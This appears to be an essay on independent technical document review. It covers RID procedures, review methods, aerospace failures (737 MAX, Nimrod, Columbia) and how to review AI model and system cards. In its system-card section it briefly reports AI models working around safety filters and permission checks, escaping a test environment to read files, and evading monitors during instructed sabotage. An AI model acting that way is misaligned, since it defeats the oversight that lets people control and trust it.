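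ECSS classes a RID as major if it affects an objective of the review, and as minor if engineers can deal with it in their normal work. Any RID that the parties cannot settle goes to the board. Under an older version of the form, ECSS's *Review Item Discrepancy (RID)* (2001), every major RID went to the decision-making authority. The form also recorded whether the suggested solution was in scope, meaning within the existing contract. Scope can matter as much as the engineering, because a solution outside the contract adds a requirement that somebody may have to pay for.

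Under the 2008 procedure, a RID counts as closed once all the parties have agreed on its disposition and on any actions, even if those actions are unfinished. CDR-017 could therefore be closed in January while the faulty requirement stayed in the document until March. The project has to monitor the action separately and tell the originator when it is complete. On the 2001 form, the supplier and customer sign to record closure, but the originator does not.

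Covington and colleagues recommend a stricter rule, under which nobody can close an action without the agreement of the reviewer who raised it. The senior reviewer stays on the team until every action is closed. They recommend this because, in some of the practices they surveyed, statistics on action items were influencing whether people accepted, rejected or reclassified them. If managers judge a project by its number of open findings, the quickest way to improve that number is to reclassify findings as minor.

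### How authors answer real findings

RIDs vary widely in importance. Lucord's *RIDS by Document and Section* collects comments from a reviewer at NASA's Johnson Space Center on draft standards for software that controls spacecraft. One corrects a reference to Table 3-2 that should be to Table 3-22. Another concerns a function that checks whether a spacecraft would accept a command before anyone sends it. The function gives no reason when the answer is no, so an operator cannot tell whether the radio link is down or the spacecraft is in the wrong state.

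In a RID titled "Call for rationale", Lucord observed that one service had become much more complex since the last draft and that the benefit was unclear. The form offered three categories: technical fact, recommended and editorial. Lucord marked this RID editorial, the same category as the wrong table number. But the reasons behind a design may be the most important thing a reviewer can ask for, and a board that sorts findings by category could easily miss the request.

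The disposition boxes on many of Lucord's forms are blank. For answers, there is a better example from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, which writes standards for space agencies. Shames (2024), in *RID processing for RASDSv2 Agency Review. Initial dispositions*, records how a working group dealt with comments on a guide to describing space data systems:

- One reviewer wanted the diagrams to use only the colours defined in an early figure. The group found that those colour codes came from another document and did not apply to this one, so it deleted the codes.
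- Another asked to move an advanced diagram nearer the beginning. The group decided that this would interrupt the introduction, and added a pointer to the diagram instead.
- A third suggested replacing the discussion of security with one of assurance. The group added mission assurance as a topic, ruled the rest out of scope and passed the suggestion to the group responsible for security.

In each case, the authors accepted that the reviewer had noticed something but chose a different remedy. They then sent the reviewers their answers and asked whether they agreed. A tally of accepted and rejected comments would leave out most of this. The group was able to settle all the comments in one meeting because none raised a significant issue, whereas comments on a spacecraft design would usually be harder to settle.

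Reviewers record review item discrepancies (RIDs) separately from the document under review. In *Disposition of RIDs submitted for CCSDS 311.0-P-1.1, for review*, Shames (2024) sent the reviewers a spreadsheet of every comment and its proposed answer, sorted once by organisation and once by page. NASA's *Review Item Discrepancy System User's Guide* (2000) describes a database at Marshall Space Flight Center with a separate copy for each review and a web form for outsiders.

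Because RIDs are kept separate from the document, authors can revise it without erasing objections, and reviewers can comment without permission to edit. But "Section 4.2, first paragraph" may refer to different text in the next issue of the document, so the RID also has to identify the issue. A later section considers the same arrangement for AI documentation.

### Four ways to read a document

None of these procedures explains how a reviewer should find the fault. Software engineers have developed several methods for doing so, and the camera requirement shows how they differ.

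In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM published a review method called inspection. A few people study the material alone and then meet under a trained moderator. One of them paraphrases it aloud, piece by piece, while the others look for errors. They record the errors but don't try to fix them in the meeting. The author corrects them afterwards, and the moderator checks the corrections. Someone paraphrasing the camera requirement would have to explain what happens when the estimates partly agree, and might get stuck.

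A checklist gives the reviewer questions such as "Does the document cover every combination of inputs?" Covington and colleagues recommend basing checklists on faults that earlier reviews missed. They also warn against grading the checklist instead of reviewing the design. A reviewer can quickly answer "yes" to the question about combinations without working through them, and the completed form won't show whether they did.

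In scenario-based reading, each reviewer follows instructions for finding one kind of fault. One might list every input and work out what happens if it is missing. Another might list every possible pattern of agreement between cameras and look for the required response to each. The second reviewer would find the gap, but only if whoever wrote the instructions had thought of that kind of fault.

In the active design reviews that Parnas and Weiss proposed in 1985, the designers write questions that reviewers must answer from the document, and choose reviewers with the right knowledge for each set of questions. They might ask, "Which position should the aircraft steer by if the estimates are 0, 0.9 and 1.2 metres?" Skimming the requirement is not enough to answer this, and if even a careful reader cannot answer, as in this case, the designers learn that the requirement is missing something.

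Lucord did something similar without being asked. To check how a draft standard reported the progress of a command, Lucord wrote out the messages it seemed to require, from the first request to the final response. The draft called for a list with an entry for each stage, but only the last message showed whether a stage had passed. Lucord questioned the point of repeating the list in every update and asked the authors whether the messages were correct. Writing out the messages gave the authors a specific example to check, rather than a general worry about inconsistency.

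### Evidence that reviews find faults

Fagan compared inspection with a less formal group review and reported that inspected programs had fewer errors in later testing. The comparison used working projects at one company, so differences between the programmers or programs could explain part of the result.

John Kelly, Joseph Sherif and Jonathan Hops studied about 200 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 1992. Inspectors found the most defects per page in requirements documents, and fewer as the work came closer to code. This supports reviewing early, though inspectors may have found more defects in requirements because English is easier to criticise than code, not because there were more to find.

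Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili ran a more controlled test in 1995. They assigned teams of graduate students to read requirements documents using different methods and compared the faults they found. Students given scenarios did better than those given checklists, and checklists were no better than no method at all. Meetings produced no net gain, because the new faults that teams found together were offset by faults that individuals had found but the team failed to record. This is the best evidence that the way people read makes a difference. However, the results may not carry over to specialists reviewing a satellite, because the subjects were students reading short documents. The experiment also did not include active design reviews.

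Covington and colleagues examined faults that reviews had missed. They collected 170 cases of what they call design escapes, meaning design defects discovered after the critical design review. Team members supplied 49 of the cases. The other 121 came from a classified set of in-orbit problems on twelve programmes, and only 79 of those 121 concerned design. The most detailed percentages appear to be based on the 49 cases from team members.

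Reviewers lacked the right skills in 72 per cent of the cases caused by inadequate review. In one case, a mostly digital unit also contained radio-frequency amplifiers. The reviewers knew about digital electronics and antennas, but none specialised in radio-frequency circuit boards. Covington and colleagues found no sign that holding more reviews, or inviting more people to each, reduced the number of faults that escaped. They judged that reviews of complete units or smaller parts should have caught 76 per cent of the faults, and that the average escaped fault had passed through two reviews.

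The 72 per cent figure is limited evidence that missing skills caused the escapes, because the study includes only failures. If reviewers lacked a relevant skill just as often in reviews that missed nothing, the missing skill would not explain the escapes. Checking this would require examining successful reviews in the same way. The team also judged what a reviewer should have noticed after the fault was known, which makes that judgement much easier. The report is also inconsistent. It sometimes applies the 72 per cent to all design escapes, and its summary gives 60 per cent for poorly staffed reviews.

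A second prominent finding is that, on projects without a tested engineering model (a trial build) by the critical design review, having one would have revealed 19 of the 21 faults. But testing eventually caught all 21, so it is not surprising that testing a little earlier would have caught most of them. The result is a good reason to build and test the model sooner, but it does not show that testing would catch the faults that only a reader can see.

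The study excludes software reviews, and its evidence on staffing comes from hardware. The same may plausibly apply to software, but the study does not show that.

### Reviewing for speed at Google

*Improving Design Reviews at Google* (Ziftci and Greenberg) has far more data than any of these studies, but it measures how quickly reviewers approved a design. Google's engineers usually write a design document before they write the software, and ask colleagues to approve it through comments in the document. Authors and approvers had complained for years that this was slow. It was often unclear who had to approve a document, or whether they already had.

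Ziftci and Greenberg built a tool to deal with this. When the author adds the tag "#approver" to a comment, the tool puts a table at the top of the document showing who has approved it, and it also sends notifications. Over four years, 41,030 authors used it to get 141,652 documents approved. The median time from creating a document to receiving the last approval was 722 hours (about 30 days), 25 per cent less than the 963 hours (about 40 days) for 108 earlier documents without the tool.

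Ziftci and Greenberg acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. The 108 documents came from 16 teams, and people identified the approvals by hand. Timing also started when the author created the document, so the total includes the time spent writing it.

Median approval time fell from 977 hours for an author's first document with the tool to 684 hours for the fourth. But the second figure includes only authors who wrote at least four documents, and they may have been faster from the start.

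The study did not count the faults that reviewers found or missed, which matters more for independent review. A shorter wait could mean that approvers stopped forgetting about documents, which would be a pure gain, or that they read them less carefully. Documents with more approvers took longer. The study treats this as a delay that authors try to avoid, but an aerospace board might regard the extra discussion as the purpose of the review.

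The process also gives authors freedoms that ECSS does not. They choose their own approvers, with no guidance on whom or how many to pick, and the median number is two. They can keep editing after someone has approved, and comments can remain unresolved after everyone has approved. This suits software that engineers can change a week later, but an outsider cannot tell from such an approval which version the approver read or whether anyone answered the objections.

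### From faults found to safety

Even a perfect count of the faults that reviewers find would leave open how many they missed. There is a way to estimate this, which software engineers borrowed from ecologists counting animals. Suppose two reviewers read the same document separately. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults, so perhaps that reviewer finds half of all faults. The estimated total is then

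20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they found 25 different faults, which leaves about five.

This works only if each reviewer's chance of finding a fault does not depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones, so the estimate is usually too low. Two digital specialists reviewing the unit with radio-frequency amplifiers might find exactly the same digital faults, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero remaining faults, even if the amplifiers had some. A reviewer with different knowledge is more useful than a second one with the same knowledge, but also makes the estimate less reliable.

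The five remaining faults could all be spelling mistakes, or one of them could destroy the aircraft. None of the studies of reading methods followed systems into service to see whether those with better reviews had fewer accidents. Such a study would be very hard to do because serious accidents are rare, and the projects with the most careful reviews also tend to have the most testing, the most experienced engineers and the largest budgets.

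Holloway points out that DO-178C checks whether software meets its requirements, and that engineers working outside the standard decide what those requirements are and how severe a failure would be. If they assign Level D to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, its developers have to meet 26 objectives instead of 71. If they overlook a hazard or write an unsafe requirement, a program can meet its requirements, pass all four stages and still endanger the aircraft.

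## How document review has failed in aerospace

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within the next two years, killing 346 people. The official inquiries into those crashes, and into the losses of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 and the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003, describe in unusual detail the documents that reviewers had. In each case, a document could have exposed the danger, but nobody used it in time, for reasons that differed from case to case.

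### The 737 MAX: a safety assessment of an earlier version

In both 737 MAX crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's new engines would have made the control column feel too light as the nose rose in tight turns at high speed. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

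During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect. Boeing therefore raised the limit on a single MCAS command from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 degrees.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of 28 from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, led by an independent chairman. The team found that Boeing had analysed failures of MCAS as specified in Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speed. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the team found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C.

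Boeing had reasons for not repeating the work. It considered high speed the critical case, and it assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds, taking one second to notice and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would travel

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. But the change in the limit made this assumption much more important. Under the old limit, the stabilizer would have stopped at 0.6 degrees after about two seconds, whatever the pilot did. Under the new one, it could keep moving for more than nine. Boeing also judged that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time.

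The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The review team found no studies that supported the figure, and pointed to research in which private pilots took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

Boeing's allowance for rare flight conditions was just as open to dispute. Boeing graded one MCAS failure as hazardous, so the probability of that failure could be no higher than 10⁻⁷. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the failure's probability by 10⁻³, because the aircraft would rarely be in the relevant flight conditions. MCAS itself could then have a failure probability as high as 10⁻⁴. The review team thought the 10⁻³ was meant for choosing test flights. The multiplication is valid only if the failure is harmless in all other conditions, but both crashes happened soon after an ordinary take-off.

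Boeing's analysis of combined failures missed the most important case, a false reading from just one of the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing examined only the scenario in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But because MCAS relied on a single sensor, it made one false reading dangerous, and this was far more likely than the double failure. When the FAA (2021) reviewed Boeing's corrections to the aircraft, it listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

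FAA engineers had little chance of noticing any of this from the documents. Boeing had produced many of them by revising papers for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was spread over several. The FAA received only summaries of the hazard assessments, and too late to influence the design. The assumptions behind the assessments were in internal Boeing papers called coordination sheets. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand the system.

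The FAA at first kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. Europe's regulator rightly recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of combined failures for certification, but Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document, and certification went ahead without it.

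The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a separate paper on this new use of the stabilizer. That paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. This is an informed guess, made with the hindsight of two crashes. The team also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules for deciding whether the MAX needed an entirely new certificate. Those rules concentrated on what had changed and what the change affected. The sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, even though MCAS depended on them.

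Congressional investigators put more of the blame on people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a culture of concealment among the main factors in the report. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the report found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA in several critical instances. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan.

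There is good evidence for both explanations, and they suggest different remedies. If the FAA missed the change because the paperwork was scattered, it could demand one complete description of each new function. If Boeing withheld information, the FAA also needs the power and staff to look for it.

Boeing's submissions most clearly failed the second and third of the five conditions of review. An outsider could not reconstruct the design of MCAS from them, and the analysis behind the claim that MCAS was safe covered a different version. Boeing did make definite claims, such as that pilots would respond within four seconds, but it recorded important assumptions where FAA reviewers were unlikely to see them.

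### Nimrod XV230: a safety case that its reviewers did not read

The reviewers of the Nimrod, an RAF reconnaissance plane derived from the Comet airliner, had the documents they needed. On 2 September 2006, shortly after Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan, a fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct.

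Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to find the danger between 2001 and 2005, when the Nimrod got its first safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

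Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a matter of filling in forms to confirm that assumption. Thirty years of service is real evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a rare fire, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave about testing. It is even weaker when the aircraft and its use have changed. British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF began flying its Nimrods more intensively in the late 1990s. There was also a specific warning in November 2004, when a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod while work on the safety case continued.

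BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". Some hazards, including H73, the risk of a fire from the hot duct, were in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had only vaguely recommended further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It later graded hazard H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had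 applied its own procedures, and apologised.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is easier to assess than most such claims, because BAE Systems had already listed the hazard and somebody only had to finish assessing it. A careful assessor might still have misjudged the risk, but seems less likely to have done so than a careless one.

The fourth and fifth conditions were not met here. Many hazards, which resemble unanswered findings, were still open at sign-off, and none of them delayed the signature. The third condition was not met either, because QinetiQ did not check whether the reports contained evidence that BAE Systems had reduced the risks. On paper QinetiQ had considerable independence, since it was a separate company from the manufacturer and had not written the safety case. But separation only leaves reviewers free to object,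 and they still have to read the document.

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, helps to explain why the project team was so inattentive. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years, and constant reorganisation had removed several of the people and offices that used to check airworthiness. In 1998 an independent team had warned that falling resources and rising demands could threaten the Nimrod's safety. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The objection was recorded and answered, but the reply addressed the people who raised it rather than what they had said.

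In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) complained of "paper safety", meaning long, obscure documents that outside contractors compiled largely from old records. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", writing them in-house and keeping them short. Short documents are easier to read, which was badly needed, but they can also leave out analysis that a reviewer needs. One of the twelve parallels Haddon-Cave listed between the Nimrod and Columbia accidents was "PowerPoint engineering".

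### Columbia: an analysis reduced to slides

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through the damage. Columbia broke up, and all seven crew members died.

While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers from NASA and its contractors tried to assess the damage. They wanted photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The engineers had to rely partly on Crater, a formula based on tests in which small projectiles hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted that the foam could go through a tile. The engineers discounted this result because the formula had usually overestimated damage and left out a dense layer at the bottom of each tile.

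One of their slides had the headline "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" meant that Crater tended to predict too much damage. The last line of the slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the test. The foam was therefore

1,920 / 3 = 640 times

as large as the piece in the test. Crater's record of overestimating damage came from small pieces, so it offered little reassurance about a piece this big. A reader who started from the last line could reasonably have concluded that nobody knew what the foam had done.

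The most senior managers probably never got that far. On 24 January the engineers presented their slides to a manager, who summarised the result aloud to the team running the mission. The team decided the foam strike did not endanger the flight.

The slide also concerned the wrong material. It was about tile, but the foam had struck the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon. The engineers had extrapolated from tests with ice to assess that part, and some of them were uncomfortable about it. After the accident, investigators fired about 1.7 pounds of foam at a panel from the front edge of a shuttle wing, and it made a hole roughly 16 inches across.

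The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was surprised that NASA officials repeatedly gave it slides in place of technical reports. It called this "endemic" use of PowerPoint an illustration of poor technical communication at the agency. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide about Crater without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

The board drew on an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the presentation of data. Tufte pointed out that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to a 640-fold difference in size. The reassuring conclusion was in the headline, while the fact that undermined it was at the bottom of a nested list. Tufte also argued that bullet points leave out the words that connect statements. He recommended that engineers write reports in full sentences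 and use slides only for things they suit, such as pictures.

Others thought Tufte was blaming the software for what people did with it. Don Norman, a design researcher, replied in 2004 that the real problem was bad talks, and that speakers should prepare a separate handout for people to read. Jean-luc Doumont, who teaches technical communication, argued in 2005 that slides exist to support a speaker, and that it is unfair to judge them as documents. This is a fair defence of slides in general, but it does not help NASA much, because the board complained that officials had supplied slides where it expected a report.

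A more serious objection comes from an earlier dispute about the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Tufte had argued that the engineers who opposed the launch might have prevented it with a better chart. In 2002 Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, and three co-authors replied that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' data and argument. Managers had overruled the engineers' recommendation not to launch. Columbia's managers had likewise turned down the request for photographs before they heard the results of the analysis, so a clearer document might not have changed their minds.

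No one can know whether a technical paper would have changed the decision made from slides, and a paper could have had the same misleading headline. But the argument would have been harder to make in full sentences: "Crater overestimates the damage from pieces of 3 cubic inches, so it will also overestimate the damage from a piece of 1,920." A form that required the range of conditions tested next to the condition in flight might have worked even better.

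Four of the five conditions failed. A reader could not follow the reasoning from the slide alone, and the evidence under the headline did not support it. One of the strongest objections never went on record, because Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the decision not to seek photographs wrong and bordering on irresponsible but never sent it to the managers concerned. The board also found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe, so an unanswered question could not hold anything up.

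### What a reviewer can look for

Like Covington and colleagues' study of escaped faults, these inquiries examined only failures, so they cannot show how often the same warning signs occur in projects that go well. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 aircraft projects describe an important function in scattered documents, and that three of those 200, and no others, later have a serious accident. Investigators will find scattered documents in all three cases, even though the other 197 projects with scattered documents had no serious accident.

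Successful reviews are also hard to study. When a reviewer finds a mistake and the developer corrects it, no accident follows for anyone to investigate. In its covering letter, the Joint Authorities Technical Review credited the FAA's process with a major role in an excellent safety record. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Two MAX crashes do not show that the process rarely works, though it is unclear from the overall record how much document review contributed.

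The important page is also easier to find in hindsight. Before the MAX crashed, the FAA and the European and Canadian regulators had all reviewed how Boeing controlled errors in the plane's development. The later team said its work was more focused because it was responding to particular events. It knew to look at MCAS, while the earlier reviewers had to consider the whole aircraft.

The signs below are therefore reasons to ask for more information, and do not by themselves show that a system is unsafe. They are worth checking because most of the questions take little effort to ask.

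| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What a reviewer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Change without re-review | Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after its last documented safety analysis. | The exact version that each analysis covers, and every change since |
| Scattered description | Boeing described MCAS across several revised documents. | One account of the function, including its inputs, its limits and what happens when it fails |
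| Open items at sign-off | BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the Nimrod's hazards open. | A list of all open items, with the name of the person who accepted each one and the reason |
| Conclusion fixed in advance | The Nimrod's assessors assumed it was "safe anyway". | The results that would have led the authors to a different conclusion |
| Summary without analysis | Columbia's managers heard an oral summary of slides, and the FAA received only a summary of MCAS hazards. | The full analysis, and a comparison of the conditions tested with those expected in use |

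## What a reviewer can check in model cards and system cards

Developers of airborne software write for a regulator who may ask for the test behind any sentence. By contrast, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) for people deciding whether to use a model that someone else had trained. Researchers had recently shown that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, a difference that overall accuracy figures had hidden.

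A card has nine fields and fills a page or two. Mitchell and colleagues completed one for a program that detects smiles:

| Field | What the developer states | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type, licence | A neural network from Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Finding smiling photographs, but not judging emotions |
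| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age and gender |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and their uncertainty | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested it on, and why | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can disclose them | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | "Smiling" was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups |
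| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | The photographs show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | CelebA does not record skin type |

Such a reader needs the result for older men, because an average over everyone would have hidden it. But the card has no field for what other designs the developer considered, or what result would have stopped the release. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card is only as reliable as the people who fill it in, and they listed third-party audits as a separate tool.

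Two related formats date from the same period. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions about a dataset's purpose, collection method and recommended uses. *FactSheets* (2018), by Matthew Arnold and colleagues at IBM, is based on manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard.

### From two pages to two hundred

The model card template suits a smile detector better than a chatbot, because a chatbot has no short list of uses and its behaviour also depends on the filters and instructions around the model. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in 2019, but for GPT-4 in 2023 it published a system card of about 60 pages. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make GPT-4 misbehave, and OpenAI showed how the model's answers had changed between an early version and the released one. Anthropic used the term "model card" for its reports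 on Claude 2 and Claude 3, and had switched to "system card" by 2025.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has about 210 pages. The two names refer to the same trained model. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. The main chapters are:

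| Chapter | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Harmful requests, mental health, bias | 18 |
| Safety when the model acts as an agent | 13 |
| Alignment: honesty, rule-breaking, evading safeguards | 49 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

Some of the original fields have shrunk. Anthropic describes the training data and process in less than a page. It says the data is a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but gives no quantities. Results are still broken down by group mainly in tests of bias and of performance in different languages.

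Other parts contain information that a company writing pure publicity would probably omit. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. An outside tester saw the model exploit a security flaw to read files outside its test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to carry out sabotage. Nearly 30 pages of the card cover whether people can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning.

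The length of a card can lead reviewers to skip what has not changed. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's 319-page card of June 2026, skips much that had not changed since earlier cards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, also concentrated on what was new when he covered Anthropic's November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is sensible for one person with a few days, but the rules for certifying the 737 MAX also directed attention to what had changed, and the unchanged sensors turned out to matter.

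### How completely developers fill in their cards

Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024). Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for most downloads. About three-quarters of the cards described the training, but only about one in six covered evaluation and a similar share covered limitations, the two sections a reviewer would want first. Many models on the site, however, are small projects whose makers never expected a reviewer. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were thin or missing, and downloads of those models rose moderately, which suggests that users value the information.

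The large developers do better, but their disclosure has not steadily improved. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, including data, computing power, risks and use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But Meta, which was in both editions, dropped from 60 to 31.

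A different set of questions can give a very different score. The AI Transparency Atlas gave xAI and Anthropic scores of about 80 per cent. It gives almost half its weight to safety tests and critical risks, and it uses language models to judge whether public documents cover each subject. xAI could plausibly score well on it while disclosing almost nothing about its data or computing power. Both scores measure how much a company discloses, so a company could score highly even if its safety argument is wrong.

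### Proposals to make cards easier to review

Leon Staufer and colleagues propose in *Audit Cards* (2025) that anyone who evaluates a model should also describe the evaluation itself. Their card covers who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest. An audit card would help a reader judge whether testers described only as "external" were independent.

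*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues, is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under it, developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how people performed on the same task.

Huzaifa Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest in *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) that a system card should list known hazards and give each a permanent identifier, as security researchers already do with software flaws. Because system cards change every few months, readers could then look up a hazard in the next version and see whether the developer had dealt with it. Somebody also has to be responsible for closing each entry. The fire hazard on the Nimrod had an identifier, H73, but the reviewers signed off the safety case without checking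 it.

### Following a claim about biological weapons

The best way to find out what a reviewer can check in a card is to trace one claim. The September cards are a good place to start because outsiders have already examined one of their claims in detail, though Anthropic and OpenAI both published newer cards in November 2026.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

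A reviewer can fairly easily establish which version was tested. Unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, its results come from the final versions of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, and it states which of the two it used. Mythos is the right choice for this claim because safeguards could hide what the underlying model can do.

The methods were automated tests and exercises with human experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, examines both. The reviewers agree that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they find the evidence thin. Most of the evidence is the judgement of experts who found the model's strategic advice and ideas inadequate. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons.

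The reviewers also question an automated test in which the model designs RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model a million tokens (small pieces of text) and two hours of tool use, and told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the people had between 2 and 10 times the resources. Their own prices suggest an even larger gap. A million tokens cost $50 and a specialist $150 to $250 an hour, so the comparison is

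$50 against $300 to $750,

or 6 to 15 times, before counting the cost of the model's graphics processor. Neither ratio shows that the model would have done better with more tokens. The reviewers' suggestion is more useful: Anthropic should publish how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score levels off well below a million tokens, the objection fails.

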